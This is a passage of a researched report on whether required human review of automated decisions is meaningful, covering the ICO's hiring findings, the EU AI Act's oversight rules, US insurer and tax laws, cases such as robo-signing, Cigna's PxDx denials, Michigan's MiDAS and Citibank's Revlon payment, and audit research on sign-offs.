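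Most of the employers disagreed, telling the ICO that the tools supported decisions rather than made them, because hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. For those candidates, managers either rubber-stamped the score or did nothing.

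In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. She is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that they are solely automated decisions, even though the employer had a policy, training, records and a human click for each candidate.

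Suppose 300 people apply, and the tool rates 60 green, 90 amber and 150 red. The manager reads all the green applications and half the amber ones, and rejects everyone else after a glance. The manager's name is on all 300 decisions in the log, but only 105 involved real consideration. The other 195, or 65%, were solely automated, and the employer owes those candidates safeguards that it has probably not set up.

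Her reading habits also determine which errors she can find. If the tool wrongly rates ten weak candidates green and ten strong ones red, she may catch some of the weak ones but will almost certainly miss all the strong ones. The employer gets another look at a weak candidate who reaches an interview, but usually doesn't see a strong candidate again after a rejection.

By contrast, the regulator's example of meaningful involvement is a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, has other material such as CVs to weigh against the ranking, and then decides on each candidate. This takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and the regulator acknowledges that these tools exist to reduce human labour. Employers must therefore either give every candidate a real review or accept that the software decides and apply the safeguards. The regulator also expects developers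 to reconsider how they design and market their tools.

The findings have some weaknesses as evidence. The chapter on human involvement does not count how many employers failed the test or measure how many good candidates were lost because of the glances. It cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, but the survey was run by a company that sells background checks. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations it thought were probably breaking the rules, and that they committed to acting on its recommendations. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful involvement.

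### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

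Most of these conditions concern what the overseer is able to do. A provider can supply clear instructions, a confidence score and an override button, and an overseer who knows about automation bias may still accept every output. The EDPS has turned similar conditions into a checklist, which helps an organisation find missing ones but cannot establish that a reviewer used the information and controls she had.

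Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by face or another bodily trait. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. EU or national law can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

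How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two reviewers judge the match. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.30 × 0.30). If the second always follows the first, they will still miss 30%. Real pairs will fall somewhere between, because they look at the same two photographs, and a poor image or a strong resemblance will mislead them both. The article does not require the organisation to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, and both know that the software has proposed a match, which primes them to see one.

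These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists by name, such as hiring and biometric identification, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

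### Doctors who must review a denial

Two American states have written rules for cases where an insurer refuses to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary. Both states did so after reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in bulk without opening patients' files.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Any software an insurer uses in the process may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

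Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to individually review a denial that involves medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which covers a nurse's note as well as a program's output.

California's statute names the records a reviewer must consider, while Arizona's focuses on the reviewer's independence. California's rule is easier to enforce because an investigator can check whether the doctor's account opened the medical history before she signed. In Arizona, an investigator has to infer from the circumstances whether the medical director exercised judgment. A director who signed 400 denials in an hour plainly did not, but one who spent three minutes on each is harder to assess, and neither statute sets a minimum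 review time.

Both rules guard only against wrongful denials. Insurers can still let software approve claims, so a treatment that should not have qualified may go through without human review. This is reasonable for a law that protects patients, since a patient may lose treatment because of a mistaken denial, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. It also leaves reviewers with fewer cases and more time for each.

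### When a signature is enough

American tax law requires much less. Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress passed in 1998, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it has "personally approved (in writing)" that determination. A higher official designated by the Treasury may sign instead. Congress wanted to stop agents from threatening penalties to make taxpayers settle.

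The statute does not specify what the supervisor must read, and the courts have declined to specify it themselves. In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), the US Tax Court rejected the suggestion that an approval form has to show how thorough the supervisor's review was, and it has repeated this since. A taxpayer who argues that the supervisor signed without studying the file will therefore usually lose if the signature is genuine and on time.

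Most of the litigation has been about when a supervisor must approve a penalty. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court in New York threw out a penalty because the IRS had not shown that a supervisor approved it by the time it issued the formal notice of tax owed. The court reasoned that approval does little once the supervisor can no longer prevent the penalty. Other appeals courts have allowed later signatures, and the Treasury issued regulations on timing in December 2024. *Chai* and the British test both address whether the human could still change the outcome, but *Chai* does not address whether she considered it.

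As an exception, a supervisor does not have to approve a penalty that is "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied this exception to a penalty for understating income that an IRS computer program had determined without any employee's involvement. So a second person must approve a penalty proposed by an agent who examined the file, but nobody has to approve the same penalty if software proposes it and no employee reviews it. Data protection law, by contrast, adds safeguards when no human is involved.

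One defence of the exception is that Congress was worried about agents misusing penalties in negotiations, and a program does not negotiate. But a program can work from a wrong record. If an employer reports a worker's income twice, the program may correctly calculate a penalty from the false figure, and the taxpayer is the first person with a reason to check it.

The signature rule has one advantage over the more detailed tests, which is that courts can enforce it. A form is either in the file or missing, and taxpayers have escaped penalties because it was missing. The question in the British test is much better, but answering it depends on what happened while a manager looked at a screen, which is harder to prove.

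### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks most such laws wrongly assume that people will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies, all of which rely on people to do this. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that oversight be "meaningful".

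According to Green, research shows that people mostly cannot provide the review the law requires. They defer to wrong outputs, override correct ones and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly, and neither explanations nor instructions to use discretion have reliably helped. If he is right, requiring "meaningful" review sets a goal without providing a way to reach it.

His second objection is that the requirement can do harm. A human in the process reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. When the system fails, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the output, even though she did not choose the software or set her caseload, and had no realistic chance of finding the error.

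Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, before they adopt one. The public could then review the justification, and an agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's proposal also has difficulties. Reviewers may do well in a trial and badly two years later, when the caseload has doubled and they have learned that the system is usually right. Green writes about government, and a private employer has no obvious public body to approve its hiring software. Approval in advance also doesn't correct errors in individual cases. If the software misreads an applicant's income, someone still has to find the error, and an official with the payslip in front of her is well placed to do it.

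One reply to Green accepts most of his evidence but suggests that the law could require, as a minimum condition for human review, a record that can prove the output wrong. Much of the difficulty he describes comes from asking people to judge a prediction, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. No document in the file contains the answer, so the official can only compare her own guess with the machine's. When she checks a proposed payment against an invoice, however, the invoice can show that the payment is wrong. Under this rule, an organisation that wanted credit for human review would have to identify the record that could expose an error, put it in front of the reviewer, give her time to compare it with the output, and keep evidence that she did. If it could not, the law would treat the decision as solely automated, even if a person had signed it.

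Parts of this minimum already exist. California's statute names the records, and the British regulator asks for manageable caseloads and logs of what reviewers considered. In the hiring case, the minimum would separate checkable claims from uncheckable predictions, which the score combines. A manager can check a claim that a candidate lacks a required licence against the application, but she can't check a prediction that the candidate will "fit", so her approval of that score would not qualify the employer for an exemption.

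Green could answer that a reviewer with the right record, enough time and full authority may still click without looking. If the review is verifiable, someone could detect this but may be unlikely to, and an organisation could learn to produce evidence of comparison as easily as it now produces signatures. The legal minimum would exclude reviews that could never have worked, but for the others an organisation would still need the evidence of performance that Green wants agencies to produce before they begin.

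## What happened where organisations required a human signature?

Reviewers at an American mortgage servicer and an American law firm signed huge numbers of documents without looking at the records behind them, and reporters have described much the same practice at a health insurer. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, sometimes with staff involved and sometimes without, and later counted the errors in both kinds of case. At Citibank, by contrast, three people looked at the payment they were approving, and all three misunderstood the screen.

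### Sworn statements about mortgages

In about half of American states, a lender usually has to go to court before it can take a borrower's home. It proves the debt with an affidavit, a written statement that an employee swears is true. The employee must have personal knowledge of the facts, which she can get by reading the company's records. When house prices collapsed after 2007, servicers, the companies that manage mortgages, needed far more affidavits, and some assigned employees to sign them all day.

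An employee who signed affidavits at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute over 22 eight-hour days. He said he usually knew little about an affidavit beyond the borrower's name and the figures in it. He did not check for the supporting documents, and he did not sign in front of the notary who certified that he had. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing".

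The practice came to light because a few borrowers had lawyers. In June 2010, a retired lawyer volunteering for Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, questioned the GMAC employee. The judge then withdrew his ruling against Bradbury and found that the lender's side had submitted the affidavit in bad faith. That autumn, GMAC, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America suspended foreclosures in many states while they reviewed their paperwork.

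GMAC replied that the fault was procedural and that it had found no wrongful foreclosures. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 servicers, and their 2011 findings partly supported this. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, but some foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was legally protected as a member of the armed forces. Most affidavits were therefore probably right about the debt, and employees who signed one a minute had little chance of finding the exceptions.

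In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, without admitting the allegations. It required anyone who signed an affidavit to have personal knowledge of the facts, which could come from reviewing the servicer's books and records. Affidavits had to be accurate, complete and backed by reliable evidence. Servicers had to train the people who signed, and could no longer pay staff or contractors by volume in ways that encouraged haste. They also had to test samples of their own work, and an independent monitor checked the results against agreed measures. Most of these measures allowed errors in up to 5% of cases.

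The law already required personal knowledge. The limits on pay and the sampling were more useful additions, because they dealt with the reasons people hurried and gave someone outside the company a way to notice the hurrying. These terms lasted three and a half years.

### Four seconds for a lawsuit

US law bars debt collectors from misleading the people they pursue. Under the doctrine of "meaningful involvement", courts have applied this rule to lawyers' signatures, because a debtor who receives a lawyer's letter will reasonably believe that a lawyer has studied the case. If no lawyer has, the letter is misleading even if the debt is real.

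In 2011 the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock for about $8,100 in credit-card debt that its client, Midland Funding, had bought from a bank. Bock sued the firm in return, and Judge Kevin McNulty's opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014) describes the firm's verification step in unusual detail. Midland sent the firm account data electronically. Software and staff without law degrees screened the data for deaths, bankruptcies, bad addresses and expired claims. Staff then filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and put it in a queue for the one lawyer who approved all the firm's New Jersey complaints.

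That lawyer viewed the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the account, with any warnings from the earlier screening, on another. If the two agreed and there were no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", and the software added his signature. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day and sometimes as many as 1,000. On the day he approved the complaint against Bock, he reviewed 673 and approved all but 10. The firm's computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

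Four seconds may not have been typical. If he worked eight hours that day, he could have spent an average of up to 43 seconds on each complaint. But more time would not have helped much, because both monitors displayed information from Midland. Comparing them could reveal a wrong address or a mistyped balance, but he could not tell whether Midland owned the account, the complaint's first allegation, because nobody at the firm had looked at the contract that transferred it. Nobody had looked at Bock's agreement with the bank either.

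The firm argued that consumer debt cases are simple enough to handle with forms and computers, that the law does not require a collector to investigate a debt in advance, and that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty answered that the complaint was misleading even if its allegations were true, because it implied that a lawyer had been involved. He accepted that the firm could automate its preparation, but held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted it or reviewed it carefully, and has inquired enough to believe reasonably and in good faith that the facts and the law support it.

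A federal judge in New York had gone further in 2009, holding in *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* that a lawyer had to look at the credit-card agreement and the client's own file before suing. Like California's rule for insurers, her standard specified which underlying records to check. McNulty preferred a general principle that later cases could fill in, so he ruled that four seconds without any inquiry was too little but did not specify how much would be enough.

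The consequences for the firm were small. The parties agreed on $1,000 in damages, the legal maximum for a person who does not prove a loss. In 2016 an appeals court set the judgment aside and asked whether Bock had suffered a real enough injury to sue. McNulty (2017) found in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* that he had, and restored the judgment. No court decided whether Bock owed the money, because he had settled the original lawsuit for $3,000.

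The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further in a separate case in 2016. It found that the firm had filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, and that its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each, sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm won most of the lawsuits by default because the debtors never responded, so nobody tested most of the claims. The Bureau ordered the firm and two partners to pay $1 million, to obtain and review documents about each account before suing, and to keep an electronic record showing that they followed the procedure. American Banker quoted a reply that described the practices as lawful at the time. In 2017, *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*, in the debt collection trade publication insideARM, reported that collection lawyers had already changed their policies.

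### Cigna's denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that doctors at Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000 of them. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many claims they had handled.

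The system, called PxDx, compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay, and marks the claim for denial if they don't match. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one described handling 50 in about ten seconds. The former executive whose team built the system said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. He defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, since an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, often as much as the claim.

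Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after patients had received their care. The company declined to give ProPublica further details.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that showed he was deficient in vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

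Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that estimate held for the 300,000 denials, 285,000 were never appealed. The reported speed is strong evidence that the doctors did not examine patient files, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. Some were probably correct under the terms of the patients' insurance, and nobody has published a re-examination of them.

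The reports led a congressional committee to ask Cigna for documents and helped prompt the state laws on medical denials. They also led to lawsuits, which remain undecided. In California, a federal judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025 and let the rest proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He held that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, but allowed them to try again. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Anyone who suspects an empty review faces a practical difficulty, because the denial letter carries a doctor's signature however the doctor reached the decision.

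By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were coordinating their questioning of witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable the parties proposed, Cigna's response is due in January 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. No court has yet ruled on the allegation that Cigna broke the law.

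### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS, which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' reports. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. A claimant who did not answer within about ten days could receive a finding of fraud without any employee having considered the case. Someone who had received $1,000 could owe that sum plus a fine of up to $4,000, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

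Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals and a federal lawsuit filed in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to have people review its fraud decisions and to re-examine the old ones. The re-examination covered 62,784 findings.

| | Findings | Wrong on recount | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
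| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was half as high in cases with some human involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Staff probably saw more of the cases in which a claimant or employer had sent a reply that somebody needed to read, while the software decided alone when nobody replied. Many claimants who didn't reply had never seen the questionnaire, so the software-only group may have contained more innocent people from the start. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a minor processing step.

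The 44% also doesn't measure how many errors staff missed, because the recount covered only the findings the agency issued. Suppose staff never dropped a correct accusation. If 85 of every 100 accusations in the second group were wrong before staff saw them, as in the first group, staff must have dropped about 73 of those 85 to end with 44% wrong, a detection rate of 86%. If only 44 of every 100 were wrong to begin with, staff caught none. The published percentages fit both cases, but they do show that the agency falsely accused thousands of people of fraud even after an employee had taken some part in the case.

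The state refunded about $21 million but fought the claimants' demand for damages, arguing first that they had sued too late and then that they could not claim damages from the state at all. It lost both arguments in the Michigan Supreme Court and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million.

### Citibank and the wrong boxes

Citibank required three people to approve a large payment: a maker who entered it, a checker who reviewed the entry, and a senior approver who released it. Staff called this the "six-eye" rule. In August 2020 the bank had to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company. It also sent them about $894 million, the entire principal Revlon still owed them, which was not due for another three years.

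The bank's software, Flexcube, could not handle the transaction directly. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), staff had to enter it as if Revlon were paying off its loans in full, while diverting the principal to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest left the bank. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes a screen where the user could tick a box marked "PRINCIPAL" and enter the number of an internal account, under an instruction to overwrite the default. The diversion worked only if the user also filled in two other boxes, "FRONT" and "FUND", although the "PRINCIPAL" entry looked sufficient by itself.

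The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, filled in only the first box. He saw an internal account number beside the word "PRINCIPAL", as he expected. The checker, his colleague at the contractor, saw the same entry and believed it was right. The approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, also reviewed the transaction and wrote in an email that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. All three had reason to expect a warning because the interest was supposed to leave.

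According to the bank's manual for the software, all three boxes had to be filled in. Checking the screen against the manual could have exposed the mistake, but none of the three people who approved the payment did so. Each relied on his own understanding of the software, and all three had the same misunderstanding, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing. An on-screen total of the money about to leave the bank would probably have been more useful than a fourth approver, because any of the three would have noticed a figure more than 100 times too large.

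Staff found the error the next day, in a routine review of where the money had gone. Citibank told the lenders about the mistake and asked for the money back. It recovered about $385 million, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage, but other lenders refused, pointing out that the sums matched exactly what Revlon owed them. In 2021 a federal judge ruled that they could keep about $500 million. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2022, and the lenders returned the money. Corporate loan agreements now commonly include a clause that requires lenders to return mistaken payments.

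### Where each check failed

A working check has five stages, from opening the record to a rejection that takes effect, and the cases did not all fail at the same stage.

| Case | Time per item | Where the chain broke | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage affidavits | About a minute at one servicer | Opening the record | Sworn testimony and one court's finding; servicers settled without admission |
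| Pressler and Pressler | Four seconds for Bock's complaint | Opening the record, which the firm had not obtained | Court finding on largely undisputed facts |
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average | Opening the record, if the reports are right | Press reports and pending lawsuits; Cigna disputes them |
| Michigan | None where software decided alone; unknown elsewhere | No reviewer in 40,195 findings; unclear in the rest | The agency's own recount |
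| Citibank | One payment, seen by three people | Comparing the right item | Court record |

The first link fails most often in these cases, and heavy workloads explain much of this. But extra time would not have helped all the reviewers equally. GMAC and Cigna already held the records, so an employee with ten minutes could have read them. Pressler's lawyer would first have needed to get the contracts from his client. At Citibank, time was not the main problem, and a rule requiring each person to look at the payment would have changed nothing because they had all looked at it already.

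The main failure in the five cases was never that a reviewer noticed an error and approved the output anyway, or that a rejection failed to stop it. Those failures may be rarer, or they may just be harder to prove, since a log can record that a file was open for four seconds but not that the reviewer had doubts. The British hiring managers who barely glanced at low-scoring candidates fit the same pattern as the first three cases.

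These cases don't show how often required signatures fail, because they became public only after something had gone wrong. Bock had a lawyer who asked for the computer records, van Terheyden was a physician who knew how to appeal, and Citibank's mistake was too large to hide. Checks that work rarely lead to a lawsuit or a headline. On the day Pressler's lawyer approved the complaint against Bock, he also rejected ten others. The people named in those complaints probably never learned that his review had spared them a lawsuit, at least for the time being.

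## What does audit research show about signed-off reviews?

Auditors examine reviews at thousands of companies every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and a regulator then inspects some of the auditors' work. Lawsuits, by contrast, expose a failed check only after it has hurt somebody. Most of the audit evidence concerns people checking figures that other people prepared, so it applies to AI output only by analogy. The methods for testing a review apply best to AI, because they depend little on who or what produced the figures.

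### How an auditor tests a review

In a management review control, a person compares reported figures with what she expected and investigates large differences. Unlike a three-way match, this review usually covers totals and often happens after the money has been paid. Larger American public companies need an outside auditor's opinion on whether such controls work, as well as on their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that perform them.

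The PCAOB's 2013 staff alert *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting*, which explains the standards without adding rules, warns auditors that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. An auditor also cannot infer that a review works just because she found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been none for the reviewer to catch that year.

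The auditor has to establish that a competent person doing the review as intended could catch a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, and that the reviewer actually did it that way. The alert gives the example of a company with four similar branches. Every month, each branch's head accountant compares expenses such as wages and utilities with the forecast and the previous year, investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer, and discusses the results with him.

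The following figures are invented. Suppose the threshold is $50,000 and an error of $1 million in the year's accounts would be material. The threshold looks strict, at only 5% of the material amount. But if every branch overstates its expenses by $45,000 a month, nobody investigates, and by the end of the year the accounts are wrong by more than twice the material amount:

4 branches × 12 months × $45,000 = $2.16 million

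A second threshold for the running total would catch this in February, when each branch reaches $90,000.

The level of detail at which accountants compare figures also matters. If a branch records a $70,000 rent bill twice and leaves out $65,000 of wages, its total expenses are only $5,000 too high. An accountant who compares totals sees nothing unusual, while one who compares each line finds two differences above the threshold.

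The report the accountant reviews must also be accurate and complete. Suppose a branch spent $380,000 against a forecast of $300,000, but the report omits a new department that spent $80,000. She sees $300,000, as forecast, and signs. She followed the procedure correctly but could not have found the error. Auditors therefore have to test the system that produces the report, including the query that selects the data, as well as the person who reads it.

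The auditor uses re-performance to find out whether the accountant did the work. She picks some months, obtains the same reports, calculates the differences herself and compares her list with the accountant's. Suppose April's utilities were $72,000 over forecast and the accountant wrote "cold spring". The explanation is plausible, but the accountant could have written it without opening a bill. The auditor needs to know what the accountant looked at, whether it supported the explanation, and whether anyone corrected the accounts if it didn't.

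### What the inspectors found

Auditors themselves often skip this work. In the PCAOB's 2010 inspections, the auditors in 46 of 309 audits (15%) lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, they also lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the accounts. The two failures tend to occur together because an auditor who trusts a control tests fewer of the transactions it covers.

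The latest reports cover inspections in 2025, mostly of audits for financial years ending in 2024. The table shows the results for the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Its last column counts the audits in which inspectors found that the auditor selected a review for testing but did not evaluate the specific procedures the reviewer performed.

| Firm | Audits inspected | Audits with too little evidence for an opinion | Of these, auditor did not evaluate what a reviewer did |
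|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 3 |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Ernst & Young | 64 | 3 | 2 |
| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 256 | 20 | 7 |

The seven cases come from very different businesses. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes a company that reviewed its forecasts of oil and gas production. The auditor did not evaluate how the reviewers judged whether the assumptions behind the forecasts were reasonable. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a company that compared its spending on long-lived assets with the budget. The auditor did not evaluate what the reviewer did to investigate the differences.

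Sometimes the auditor also failed to check the data that a control relied on. At one Ernst & Young client, reviewers checked the amounts set aside for customer sales incentives. The PCAOB (2026) found that the auditor had not evaluated how the reviewers assessed the budgets behind those amounts or whether certain data they used were accurate and complete. The PCAOB did not fault any of the three Deloitte audits for failing to evaluate reviewers' procedures, but it found that in one of them the auditor had tested controls over revenue without testing any control over the contract dates those controls relied on.

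In one case, KPMG audited a lender where a separate team was supposed to re-examine the risk ratings of a sample of commercial loans each year, following a plan that the board's audit committee had approved. KPMG tested this review but did not evaluate the team's failure to finish it for every lending unit in the plan.

These findings concern auditors and don't show whether the companies' reviewers did their jobs. The inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They also select most audits for their apparent risk and examine only parts of each one, so seven in 256 is not an estimate of the rate for audits in general.

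The trend is also difficult to interpret. The Big Four's combined rate of audits with too little evidence fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, also improved but were still at 34% and 33%. Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) observes that the Big Four's progress accelerated as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow.

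The regulator was changing at the same time. Ellis (2026) reports in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* that it has new leaders, a smaller budget and deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. Fewer inspections cannot explain the fall at KPMG or PwC, because the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each firm in both 2024 and 2025, with the same mix of risk-based and random selections. Inspectors could still have searched each audit less thoroughly or judged what they found more leniently. The published rates can't show whether the fall came from such changes or from better auditing.

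### Signing for work nobody did

Auditors also sign for their own checks. An audit programme may contain hundreds of steps, such as tracing a sample of invoices to delivery notes, and a junior auditor initials each one when she finishes it. Premature sign-off means marking a step complete without doing the work or noting the omission. The file looks the same whether or not she did the work, so researchers have mostly measured the practice through anonymous questionnaires of auditors.

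Rhode (1978) surveyed American accountants for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, an inquiry set up by their profession. More than half of those who replied said they had at some point signed off an audit step without completing it. Later surveys asked about a broader group of shortcuts, including accepting weak explanations from a client, skimming documents and dropping awkward items from a sample. Willett and Page (1996) surveyed newly qualified British accountants, and 22% said they had never taken such shortcuts. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2003) found that 63% of the Australian auditors they surveyed sometimes took them.

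Such figures show what share of auditors have signed off prematurely, but give little indication of how many checks they skipped. Suppose 100 auditors sign 1,000 steps each and 60 of them have signed prematurely. If each of the 60 did so once, 0.06% of the signatures are false. If each did so 50 times, 3% are false. A survey that asks auditors whether they have ever done it would get the same result in both cases. The consequences also depend on which steps they skip. An experienced auditor may skip a step she rightly considers pointless, while a hurried one may skip the only step that could have exposed a fraud.

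Nearly all the figures are self-reported. Auditors could lose their jobs for this, so some probably deny it even in an anonymous survey. Others may admit to it because they interpret the question broadly. Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997) asked auditors direct questions and also used the randomised response technique, which is designed to encourage honesty. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 65 of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other 15 come from the 50 or so who answered truthfully, which implies a rate of about 30%. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission, but the estimate is less precise because the coin decides about half the answers.

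Auditors most often cite time budgets as the explanation. A firm allots hours to each part of an audit and judges staff partly on whether they stay within them. An auditor who runs out of time can ask for more, skip some work, or finish it in the evening without recording the hours. Unrecorded hours allow this year's audit to be completed, but the firm bases next year's budget on the recorded hours, so that budget is also too small.

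The evidence that tighter budgets produce more false signatures is mixed. Kelley and Margheim (1990) found that auditors reported more quality-reducing shortcuts as pressure rose, but fewer when it became extreme, probably because auditors see little point in cheating to meet a budget everyone knows is impossible. Malone and Roberts (1996) found no clear link with time pressure, but the auditors they surveyed reported fewer shortcuts when they thought their firm had strong review procedures and penalties. Both studies are correlational, and auditors who cut corners may describe their budgets as tight to excuse themselves.

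Experiments provide some better evidence about supervision. Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004) told some auditors to expect a supervisor to review their work face to face and others to expect an electronic review. Those expecting a face-to-face review felt more accountable, took longer, produced better work and relied less on the previous year's file. A supervisor who reads the file remotely sees mostly the initials, but one who meets the auditor can ask what an invoice showed, and an auditor who never opened it will struggle to answer.

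The audit file itself may not be reliable evidence of what happened. In 2016, the PCAOB found evidence through its oversight that audit documents had been improperly altered for inspections, and it warned firms that this breaks its rules (Whitehouse, 2016).

### Checklists that narrow the search

A firm worried about skipped work may give staff a standard checklist so that everyone at least considers the same points. Two well-known experiments suggest that such checklists can make auditors' judgments about fraud worse.

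Pincus (1989) asked 137 auditors at a large firm to assess the risk of fraud in a case, drawn either from a company where fraud had occurred or from one where it had not. Half the auditors used a questionnaire of "red flags", or warning signs, and half did not. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of signs, but they rated the risk in the fraud case lower, and so less accurately, than the auditors without it. In the no-fraud case, the two groups did about equally well, which makes it unlikely that the auditors without the questionnaire were simply more suspicious of everyone.

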